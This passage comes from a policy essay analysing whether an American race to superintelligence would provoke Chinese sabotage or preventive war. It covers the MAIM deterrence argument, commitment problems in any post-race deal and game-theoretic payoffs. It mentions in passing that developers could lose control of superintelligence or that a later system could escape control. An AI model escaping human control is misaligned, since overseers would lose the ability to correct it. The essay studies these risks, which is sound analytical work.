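Katzke and Futerman, who think that racing is a trust dilemma, also argue that it invites a preventive attack, meaning force or sabotage used to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. They start from the premise, which Aschenbrenner accepts, that superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent. Today, China could lose a war with the United States and still destroy American cities, so Washington has good reason not to start one. In 1990 the American and Soviet governments agreed to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike by favoring weapons that could survive one. Chinese strategists also want both sides to remain vulnerable, a condition they call "asymmetric strategic stability", but if The Project succeeded, only China would be vulnerable.

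Katzke and Futerman have in mind a limited Chinese attack on data centers and chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear ones. They don't expect Beijing to respond with an all-out nuclear attack, which could bring about the ruin it was trying to avoid. Chinese leaders might judge that Washington would not start a nuclear war over a limited attack, so having that option could make some kind of attack more likely.

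They say the United States can race without a serious risk of war only if China has not grasped what superintelligence means, does not know how close the Americans are, or thinks it can win. None of these conditions fits well with the reasons for racing.

If China has not grasped the stakes, it is not racing, and the United States has lost its main reason to hurry. It would also be hard to keep China unaware while Americans argued in public for a national project. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, claims that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world described in *Situational Awareness* more likely.

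Katzke and Futerman doubt that Washington could hide American progress from China, because any method that lets inspectors find a secret project would also expose the American one. China will be confident enough of winning to hold off from attack or sabotage only if the race is very close, and in that case the United States has no lead to spare for safety.

This argument counts against racing in general, but even more against Aschenbrenner's plan. Before China has any reason to accept the offer, it must understand superintelligence, see that the Americans are close to it and believe that it has lost the race.

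Katzke and Futerman's list is incomplete, though. China might fully understand the situation and still hold back because an attack would probably fail or do China too much harm. It might also hold back because it expects the winner to treat it tolerably. Aschenbrenner's plan needs at least one of these to be true, and Katzke and Futerman discuss only the first at any length.

Katzke and Futerman point out that if an American advantage grew gradually, China would see it coming and have time to interfere. A sudden jump would leave China little time, but they think developers would then be most likely to lose control of the system. Such a jump would also give Washington only weeks or months to convince Beijing that the race was over and agree on terms.

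### What happens if the spies fail

Aschenbrenner puts security first because he thinks Chinese spies could otherwise take the whole American lead. Katzke and Futerman reply that stopping the spies would make an attack more attractive to China, because China could no longer keep pace by stealing research and models.

They doubt that any project could be perfectly secure, since people make mistakes, take bribes and change their minds, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They also expect strict security to deter talented researchers and to concentrate the work in fewer places, so a rival would need to hit fewer targets. Aschenbrenner's measures against theft could therefore leave The Project more vulnerable to missile attack.

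Partial security could ease the dilemma. Stopping half of the thefts might leave China behind but still hoping to catch up, which is probably the least dangerous position for it to hold. Spying can also calm a government. If a Chinese agent reported that an American training run had disappointed its developers, Beijing would have a reason to wait. Without agents inside, Chinese officials would have to estimate American progress from satellite photographs of enormous new buildings, and cautious officials would overestimate it.

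Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that letting China steal the models would be no safer, because both countries would then go through the intelligence explosion in the tight race he most fears. That is a good reason to want secure laboratories. But he treats security as protection for the lead and does not consider how a rival would react if it could no longer see what the project was doing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

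The best-known argument that rivals would stop an American project is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. They claim that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

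Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because the rival could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect other states to act before the project is finished.

They describe the possible actions as an escalation ladder:

- Spies learn what the project is doing and where it is weak.
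- Hackers or insiders secretly damage training runs, data or chip production, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
- Open cyberattacks disable data centers or the power stations that supply them.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy the same targets.
- The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict becomes a wider one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but that nobody can fully protect a large project against them. No current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, adding several years that would be hard to fit into Aschenbrenner's timetable. It would also bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would still be vulnerable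 to hackers and disloyal staff.

If MAIM works as described, China does not attack, because Washington expects sabotage and never makes its bid, much as the nuclear powers avoid attacking each other. Hendrycks and colleagues say this deterrence already exists by default but needs care. They want each side to know what the other would do at each stage of escalation. They would also put large data centers far from cities, use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and have governments agree not to fortify their data centers. They cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses as a precedent. The superpowers accepted it because a country with such defenses might have been tempted to strike first.

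Aschenbrenner recommends the opposite of this last proposal. He wants strong physical protection for the clusters, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of such protection could convince a rival that the United States was preparing to dominate it.

#### The objection to a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the argument to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and leading researchers, which any satellite could find and a preventive attack could destroy. They also say a large share of those researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Aschenbrenner's severe vetting would presumably exclude many of them, so The Project would either lose much of its talent or accept a risk he considers intolerable.

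Hendrycks and colleagues mainly object that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce" to permanent inferiority or to the risk of extinction. Their tree of possible outcomes branches on whether China sabotages the project, which country pulls ahead, whether the leader keeps control of its AI, and whether it gets a decisive weapon. The United States wins outright on only one path. On another, it avoids sabotage, pulls ahead and keeps control of its AI but gets no decisive weapon, so the balance of power hardly changes, and China still treats the attempt as a grave provocation. They call extreme escalation the typical outcome, though the tree shows only that it could happen in several ways.

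The objection applies to Aschenbrenner, with two qualifications. He does not assume that China will wait quietly, and he offers it noninterference at the end of his plan. But until that offer arrives, Beijing would see what Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a government project whose supporters say openly that they mean to win.

### Would sabotage work, and would it deter anyone?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. MAIM could support their case against racing, but they find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program. Other writers are more skeptical. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 reply to MAIM *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In the same month, David Abecassis of the Machine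 Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, asked what would have to change before MAIM could meet the conditions for deterrence.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when the threat must be carried out. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so its threat works even if the attack took it by surprise. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so the saboteur must notice the danger, recognize it as serious and act in time. A failed attempt may leave it facing an angry rival with superintelligence.

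It is also unclear what would trigger the sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI systems improve gradually, and nobody has defined the point at which developing a more capable model counts as a bid for dominance. China could attack early and risk a war over a commercial product, or wait for proof and possibly act too late. Inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but they would need the kind of agreement that Aschenbrenner thinks cannot come before the US has established its lead.

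Secret sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent, which makes it better suited to slowing a rival down. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover. But if the victims blame a software bug, they have no reason to give up the project. To frighten Washington off, Beijing would have to let Washington know who was responsible, and it would then lose much of the protection of secrecy.

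China might only need to slow the American project down. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, and a seven-month setback would erase a lead of that size. To erase a healthy two-year lead, China would have to cause a two-year setback. This is a point in Aschenbrenner's favor, because a large lead would be harder to erase through sabotage. But the United States would be more vulnerable while it was still building that lead.

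The threat of retaliation in kind would also restrain China less than the United States. If each country destroyed the other's largest data centers, the United States would lose its path to a decisive advantage, while China would give up a race it expected to lose anyway. China might consider itself better off. To deter it, Washington would have to threaten something Beijing valued more than its AI program, which would put the conflict near the top of the escalation ladder.

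The United States might use sabotage too. Aschenbrenner told Patel that it should be preparing a cyberattack like Stuxnet against the Chinese project. A successful attack would lengthen the American lead, but it would also show Beijing that cyberattacks on AI projects were now normal, when the Americans had more to lose from them.

### Would China risk a war?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over superintelligence. Nobody has built one, and leaders who have never seen one are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the program, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looked harmless, citing Wildeford and Delaney and a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and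 Hiwot Demelash.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for expecting an attack. States have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

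China's disbelief in superintelligence protects the United States now, while the technology is hypothetical and American data centers mostly serve customers. A plan that deliberately convinced China that an American victory was approaching would end that disbelief. The nuclear risk would deter China for longer, because its leaders still could not be sure whether Washington would answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

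Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. This is partly unfair, because Aschenbrenner expects attempts at sabotage and proposes to leave the Chinese government in place. But they are right that something is missing, since he never explains how The Project would get through the period in which he expects those attempts.

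#### If nuclear deterrence survives

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the premise that makes an attack tempting. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from submarine tracking, missile defenses and similar threats, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Beijing agreed, it could let the United States build superintelligence first and still expect to be able to retaliate against any attack.

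If he is right, the period before the offer is safer, but the plan is weaker. Under the plan, China would accept American terms because the United States could defeat it despite its nuclear weapons. If those weapons still protected it, China could refuse the deal and continue its own research. Greater American superiority would give China more reason to accept the offer, but also more reason to attack before it came.

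Even if Fearon is right, Beijing might not believe him. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make governments quick to strike in a crisis. A country that feared for its deterrent might let computers decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system shows some precedent for. Rendall and colleagues think this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. China could therefore make a war more likely without planning to start one.

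#### Would faster progress steady relations?

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, argues that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her to support the view that AGI might lead to fewer wars caused by misperception and miscalculation, because it could supply better information and be less prone to human bias and emotion.

One cause of war is that both governments expect to win, and that could happen here. Rendall and colleagues explain that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If AI gave both governments a more accurate picture of their relative strength, the weaker one would be more likely to back down.

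However, a government may start a preventive war because it correctly sees that it is losing ground and will be defenseless in a year. Better information would help keep the peace if it showed Beijing that American progress was slower than feared, but it would make an attack more likely if it confirmed that the United States was about to win.

#### What governments and players have done

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building nuclear weapons, which gives some reason to think China would also hold back. Some Americans proposed attacking Soviet nuclear sites while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear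 program.

In these cases the United States was the stronger country, and by holding back it accepted that a rival would be able to retaliate in a future war. In Aschenbrenner's plan, China would be the weaker country and might lose its own ability to retaliate if it held back. It would have more to fear from waiting than Washington did, but also more to fear from attacking, because the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons.

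The record of secret sabotage is less comforting, because Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, did not start a war. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that China would try spying and covert interference first, and would attack openly only if those had failed and the danger looked immediate.

Simulations point to a higher risk of war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), in which the runners-up in a race to powerful AI regularly fought. A game is weak evidence of how often this would happen, because its players risk no lives by going to war. The paper's explanation is more useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a country that has fallen behind is likely to feel justified in attacking if no treaty is already in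 place to protect other states' autonomy once the AI is in use. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference could become such a treaty, but his plan offers it only after the race has been decided.

A war could start over Taiwan and its chip factories even if neither government meant to attack a data center. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan were both forecast for about 2027. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

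### Strike or wait?

A small calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. Suppose that China's leaders give a value of 1 to keeping the present balance of power and 0 to being at the mercy of a dominant United States. A strike has an even chance of preserving the balance, and its expected cost is 0.3. That cost could represent a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war three times as bad for China as American domination. The strike is then worth

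0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Suppose also that the American offer is worth 0.6 to China if Washington honors it and nothing if Washington breaks it. If q is the chance that Washington will honor it, waiting for the offer is worth 0.6q. Waiting is better when

0.6q > 0.2, or q > 1/3.

So with these numbers, Beijing needs only moderate trust in the United States to hold back. The arguments discussed above were made without these numbers, but each would change at least one of them. The table illustrates each argument, and each row changes only the values shown in it.

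| Argument | Changed value | Trust needed to prevent a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | More than 33% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: sabotage is fairly easy and can stay secret | Success 0.7, cost 0.1 | Even complete trust only ties |
| Katzke and Futerman: China may expect a limited attack to stay limited | Cost 0.2 | More than 50% |
| Wildeford and Delaney: sabotage probably won't work | Success 0.3 | Any at all |
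| Burdette and Demelash: attacking a nuclear power is too dangerous | Cost 0.6 | None |
| Fearon: China's deterrent would survive | A broken promise still leaves 0.1 | More than 20% |

The result depends heavily on the kind of attack China is considering. An open attack on a nuclear power has a high cost, and Burdette and Demelash's row is probably the best guide to it. Covert sabotage has a much lower cost, so it can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. Sabotage with a 30 percent chance of success and a cost of 0.1 is worth as much to China as the strike in the starting case. This is another reason to expect sabotage well before a missile strike.

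The calculation also leaves out China's chance of catching up. If that chance is 30 percent, and catching up would preserve the balance, waiting is worth at least 0.3 even without counting an American offer, so a strike worth 0.2 would be a mistake. China trails by months today and has narrowed the gap before, so it has good reason to keep competing.

China's hope of catching up would fade as the United States approached a healthy lead. At first, the American clusters would be no better defended than before, so an attack would be just as likely to succeed, and China would have less reason to wait. Later, superintelligence might improve the defenses enough to make an attack pointless. The danger is greatest after China has lost hope of catching up and before these defenses are in place. Aschenbrenner's offer would have to arrive very early in this period to prevent an attack.

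Until an offer arrives, Beijing also has to guess whether one will come. Suppose it sees an even chance that Washington will make an offer and, given how little would bind the winner, an even chance that Washington will then keep its word. The chance of both is one in four, which is below the one-third needed for China to wait in the starting case, so China strikes. If Washington had already made the offer, an even chance that it would keep its word would be enough for China to wait.

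## Would China believe the offer and accept it?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to accept a deal once they know they have lost, because they will have no better option. A government in that position may well sign even if it doesn't believe the terms will be honored, but such a deal may not last.

### When the weaker side gives in

War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should suit both of them better than fighting. James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries sometimes fail to reach one.

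In one of his models, a state takes what it wants in a dispute, and its rival either puts up with this or goes to war. Let x be the share of the disputed benefits that the first state takes, p its chance of winning a war, and c the cost of the war to its rival. By fighting, the rival can expect 1 − p − c. By giving in, it keeps 1 − x. It therefore gives in as long as

x ≤ p + c.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's ideas to superintelligence, describes a country with an 80 percent chance of winning a war. If its rival would lose another 10 percent of what is at stake by fighting, that country can take 90 percent without a war. With a decisive advantage, the country's chance of winning is close to 100 percent and it can take nearly everything, so this part of the theory supports Aschenbrenner.

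A country can also accept a deal without trusting the other side, as Soviet Russia did in 1918. That February the German army was advancing into Russia, and the new Soviet government had almost no army left. Lenin persuaded his colleagues to accept harsher terms than those they had refused weeks earlier, and Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk. He wanted to gain time, and his government repudiated the treaty in November, two days after the armistice that ended Germany's war in the west. If China accepted an American offer to gain time, it would have strong reasons to hide chips and keep a secret research program going.

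The model also assumes that both governments know the odds. Fearon illustrates what can happen when they don't with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders did not want a war in Asia, but they thought they would almost certainly win one. They expected Japan to settle for less because it was weaker, and they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in repeated exchanges in 1903. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japanese forces, but if Japan had announced that its army was good, Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Japan attacked in February 1904 and won.

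Washington could make the same mistake as Russia. The available measures of the American lead are rough, and a Chinese spy inside an American laboratory might know more about that laboratory's problems than American officials know about China's best unreleased models. Officials who were sure that Beijing had no choice would see little need to make the offer generous. In Fearon's model, a state that knows the least its rival will accept offers only that. If it has to guess, its best choice is often to demand enough to risk war.

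### The winner's promise

Even if China agreed that it had lost, it would have to decide whether it could trust the offer. The forum post gives two main reasons for war from Fearon's account. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength, and they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. The post describes the second, the commitment problem, as the greater danger as superintelligence approaches.

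Under Aschenbrenner's offer, Washington would promise to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. It would have to keep that promise, perhaps for decades, when China could no longer punish it for breaking its word. China has good reason to believe such a promise while it can still do serious harm, but it would need the promise most after the United States has gained a decisive advantage, when it would have much less reason to believe it.

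Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. They include preventive war, situations where striking first gives an advantage, and bargaining over something that will determine the two sides' later bargaining power. Aschenbrenner's plan involves all three. The third arises because the plan asks China to give up its own superintelligence project, which would be its main source of influence in any later dispute.

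Speed matters because a rising power could otherwise pay in advance. Suppose the benefits at stake are the same every year for 20 years. By resisting now, China could expect 40 percent of them after costs, which is eight years' worth in all. Once power has shifted, nothing guarantees China more than 5 percent. If the shift takes k years, and the United States hands over everything during those years, China can count on at most

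k + 0.05(20 − k).

This comes to eight years' worth only if the shift takes about 7.4 years. Aschenbrenner thinks two years could be decisive, and a two-year shift would give China 2.9 years' worth. He also expects superintelligence to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Most of the benefits would then come late, when China could rely only on the promise.

Aschenbrenner could reply that a country made enormously rich by rapid growth would gain little by cheating, because it could keep its promise to China for a tiny fraction of its income. I think this answers the worry about greed, but the country might also break its promise out of fear.

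Powell describes a separate cause of war that fits this case. A state may attack to eliminate a threat if it expects that to cost less than deterring it. After a deal, the United States would have to watch China for secret projects indefinitely. Aschenbrenner expects weapons of mass destruction to keep getting cheaper, which would make any project the United States missed more dangerous. If superintelligence also made it easy to disarm China, a future president might decide that disarming it was safer than continuing to watch it.

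Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he hopes that American constitutional traditions will prevent this. He allows that China might leave other countries alone if it won, but he is unwilling to rely on it. Chinese leaders could be just as unwilling to rely on American restraint. That the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s should reassure them a little, but an attack then would have meant a long war, while a country with a decisive advantage could attack with little loss to itself.

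An announcement wouldn't help much either. Fearon shows that when a government has nothing to lose by making a statement, the other side should learn nothing from it, because a government will say whatever gets it the best result. He was writing about threats, but the logic also applies to reassurance, since Washington would promise noninterference whether or not it meant it. Leaders can make their statements more believable by giving themselves something to lose, such as political support at home if they break their word. A treaty approved by the Senate might do this. But by then Americans would have spent years hearing that the Chinese Communist Party threatened the survival of freedom, and they might punish a president for keeping a promise to it.

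### What could bind the winner?

A promise is believable when the party making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or is unable to break it. Several arrangements might make the American offer believable, though a decisive American advantage would weaken most of them.

#### A Chinese deterrent that survives

China would be best protected if it could still destroy American cities. The United States could agree not to build the missile defenses, submarine trackers and drone swarms that Aschenbrenner describes, and let China verify that it had not. Breaking the promise would then carry the same risk as starting a nuclear war today.

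However, China could then refuse the deal, so Washington would have to offer it medicines, technology and growth, and probably limits on American work. Such a trade is possible, but the United States would give up the military advantage that Aschenbrenner wants it to win.

#### Shared control of hardware

The two governments could put their most advanced chips in facilities that run only when both approve, so China could shut them down if the United States broke its word. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, another forum post, goes further and proposes a shared AI program under multilateral oversight.

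The arrangement is vulnerable because a host government can seize a data center. Spreading the data centers among several countries, as Oppenheimer's group proposed for atomic plants, would protect China only while most of the world's computing power stayed inside the arrangement. This would also have to begin before the United States had its own superintelligence, because a finished model can run on chips outside the arrangement.

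#### Allied vetoes

The allies that Aschenbrenner wants as a check on The Project could hold a formal veto over any attack on China. They have some influence now, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that France, Britain and the European Union act early, using whatever influence they have. They would form a coalition open to any country and announce roughly which steps by a leading AI power would provoke a response.

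China might doubt that America's allies would take its side against the United States. The larger problem is that an advantage great enough to defeat China would also let the United States ignore France and Britain. Britain lost its say over the atomic bomb in much the same way.

#### Inspection in both directions

American inspectors could visit Chinese data centers while Chinese inspectors visited American ones. This would make the deal look less like a surrender and give both sides early warning of cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish such verification from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile. They think enforcement would have to be very strong if a decisive advantage were at stake, and might have to respond to even small violations. They find few concrete proposals for it and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting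 point.

Sanctions would do little to a country that no longer needed foreign trade. A Chinese inspector might discover that an American system had begun designing weapons to use against China, but that would help only if China could still respond. The United States would also hesitate to give Chinese experts access to the algorithms that gave it the lead.

#### Staged exchange

Governments can also divide a deal into small steps, so that neither risks much at once. China might close one data center each time the United States opened a laboratory to inspectors or transferred a useful technology. This works as long as both sides have something left to withhold. Near the end, China would have given up most of its chips while the United States still had its superintelligence, so the last steps would again depend on trust.

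The deal could have the United States give first, which would favor China and reverse the order in Baruch's plan. By the arithmetic above, the United States would also have to start giving years before power shifted. A deal that starts after the United States has clearly won would come too late for this.

#### AI systems that enforce the deal

Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. In principle, the two governments could build a system together, satisfy themselves that it would carry out the treaty, and give it control of something they both needed. Aschenbrenner may have had this in mind when he spoke of "opposing AIs".

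Nobody can yet inspect an advanced model and establish what it will do in every situation. China would have to trust either an American system that it could not fully understand or a Chinese one that was, by assumption, much weaker. This remedy therefore depends on solving much the same problem that makes superintelligence dangerous. If researchers learn to verify a model's goals reliably, it could become the best of the remedies, because it would not require China to keep the power to retaliate.

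### Does declaring a race create one?

Critics of racing also argue that by the time the United States had won, the race itself would have made an agreement harder to reach, partly because of how Beijing would react at the start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect China to be much less likely to race if the United States holds back. If the United States raced, Chinese leaders would see that they had to race too to avoid domination, and they might conclude that mutual restraint was impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numerical payoffs, which they revise as their argument proceeds. A higher number is a better outcome for that country.

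| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The figures are meant only to rank the outcomes. In the third row, a country still never does worse by racing, and it does better whenever its rival races. The situation becomes a trust dilemma only when the last row adds the gains from cooperation. With those final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three. A Chinese government that put the chance of American restraint at one in two would therefore hold back, but it would race if Washington announced a national project to win and so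 lowered that estimate below one in three.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that China may race whatever Washington says. RAND's *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which governments weigh the benefit of being first against risks such as war and loss of control. It suggests that their incentives will continue to favor acceleration. The model simplifies the present competition and cannot show what Chinese leaders believe, but it shows that a government might race even after thinking carefully about the dangers.

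### Is China racing?

In 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of such a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that do much of the lobbying to interest groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information and exaggerated a foreign threat.

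Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had reached a similar view in July 2025. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers were releasing many of the best models for anyone to download. They also cited Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea that China was racing. These sources overlap a good deal, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's co-authors and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh.

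Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Anthropic says Beijing is also spending heavily on AI and chips, and that Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones. These companies can race hard without government orders. By the tests Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used, the United States was not racing in 2025 either.

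Chinese public statements do not settle the question. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, took a cooperative line in February 2025. A headline on the website China-US Focus quoted her as saying that if the two countries work together, "we'll find a way to keep AI under control". She may well mean it, but a government racing in secret would also be happy for its retired diplomats to say this, just as Washington would promise noninterference whether or not it was sincere. How Beijing uses its chips is better evidence, and so far it has not pooled them in a single national project.

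If China is not racing, the United States has more time than Aschenbrenner assumed and more to lose by provoking China. He expected Beijing to join the race mainly because AI was becoming powerful and profitable, which American diplomacy could do little to prevent. AI progress and American provocation may work together. A Chinese leader who saw American models improving every few months would probably want better ones, but might not start an emergency program unless he also heard that the United States meant to use its models to dominate China.

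### What years of secrecy would do

A deal after the race would need inspectors, shared technical standards and officials on each side who knew their counterparts. But under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would spend the preceding years keeping chips and knowledge from China and hiding its most important work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race encourages secrecy, raises tensions and makes cooperation less likely. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the race narrative does harm even if it fails to start a race, because the mistrust it creates destroys chances to cooperate on AI.

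The Cold War lends some support to both views. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it as proof that rivals can cooperate substantially, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty despite their hostility and secrecy. But the treaty's inspections began almost 40 years after the first Soviet atomic test and followed many earlier negotiations. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, the United States and China would have to develop similar habits of negotiation and inspection in a few years, while each was trying hardest to keep the other out.

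Export controls are a partial exception. Because the United States is denying China advanced chips, it can later offer to restore access to them. That offer loses value as Huawei and other Chinese firms learn to make their own, so Washington has a reason to make it before the race is over.

Governments could keep some contacts open even during a race. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI similarly, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its superintelligence. They add that sharing would signal that a country wants to avoid a race. The Project could do this too, but it would have to separate safety methods from the algorithms it was protecting, and some research contributes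 to both.

### Would the winner still want a deal?

Washington may also lose interest in bargaining once it has won. Aschenbrenner gives it two reasons to make the offer: to prevent a last Chinese attack and to keep superintelligence from spreading. The first no longer applies once American defenses can stop any attack. The second still does, but a country with a decisive advantage could destroy Chinese data centers instead of negotiating over them.

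Part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument suggests that a winner might have reasons to keep bargaining, and they do not claim that it would stop. They point out that the risks of AI continue after somebody builds AGI. A later system could escape control, a small group could seize one, or a series of disruptions could wear down institutions until they failed. The United States might want China's help with these dangers.

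Still, the American interest in a deal would be strongest while China could do serious damage, which is also when China would have its best reason to believe the promise. Aschenbrenner wants to wait until it is clear that the United States will win, but waiting even slightly too long would weaken both the American interest in a deal and China's reason to believe the promise.

### Would an earlier offer do better?

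Uncertainty about who will win does not by itself create terms that both governments would accept. It might still give each a reason to accept a fair deal, as insurance against losing.

Suppose a race ends in disaster for both countries with probability r, and that otherwise the winner takes everything. If the United States has a chance w of winning, racing is worth w(1 − r) to the United States and (1 − w)(1 − r) to China. The two add up to 1 − r, so a deal that avoids the race leaves r to divide between them, whatever w is. Take a 20 percent risk of disaster:

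| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 4% | 20% |

An early deal and a late one are both possible as long as the danger remains, but the early deal is much more equal and leaves China enough power to respond if the United States cheats. It may also appeal more to governments that care above all about survival, because they would give up some chance of complete victory to avoid complete defeat. Once the United States has built a superintelligence and secured control of it, r is close to zero, which leaves almost no room for a deal.

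Optimism can prevent an early bargain. If the American government puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and the Chinese government puts its own at 50 percent, their estimates add up to 130 percent. Racing then looks so good that no deal satisfies both unless they see at least a 23 percent risk of disaster. Russia and Japan had the same problem in 1904. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the main danger is the long period before AGI when nobody knows what the technology can do. She thinks this ambiguity makes governments more likely to miscalculate, so she sees some advantage in getting through that period quickly.

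Supporters of negotiating from strength also argue that rivals ignore offers from a country without leverage, as Moscow did before American missiles reached Europe. But the United States already has some leverage in AI because China wants American chips, and it could use that in talks without waiting for a decisive advantage.

Waiting also assumes that the moment of victory will be recognizable. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that governments will probably identify the point at which AI became decisive "only in hindsight". If so, an American president waiting for proof of victory might wait until China could no longer hold him to a promise.

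## What would the United States do with its lead?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen supposes that the United States builds AGI a year or at most two before China, and asks "Then what?" Chinese leaders would know by then that AGI was possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would hurry to build their own. Branwen wants people who favor racing to state plainly what America would do in the meantime to make its victory last.

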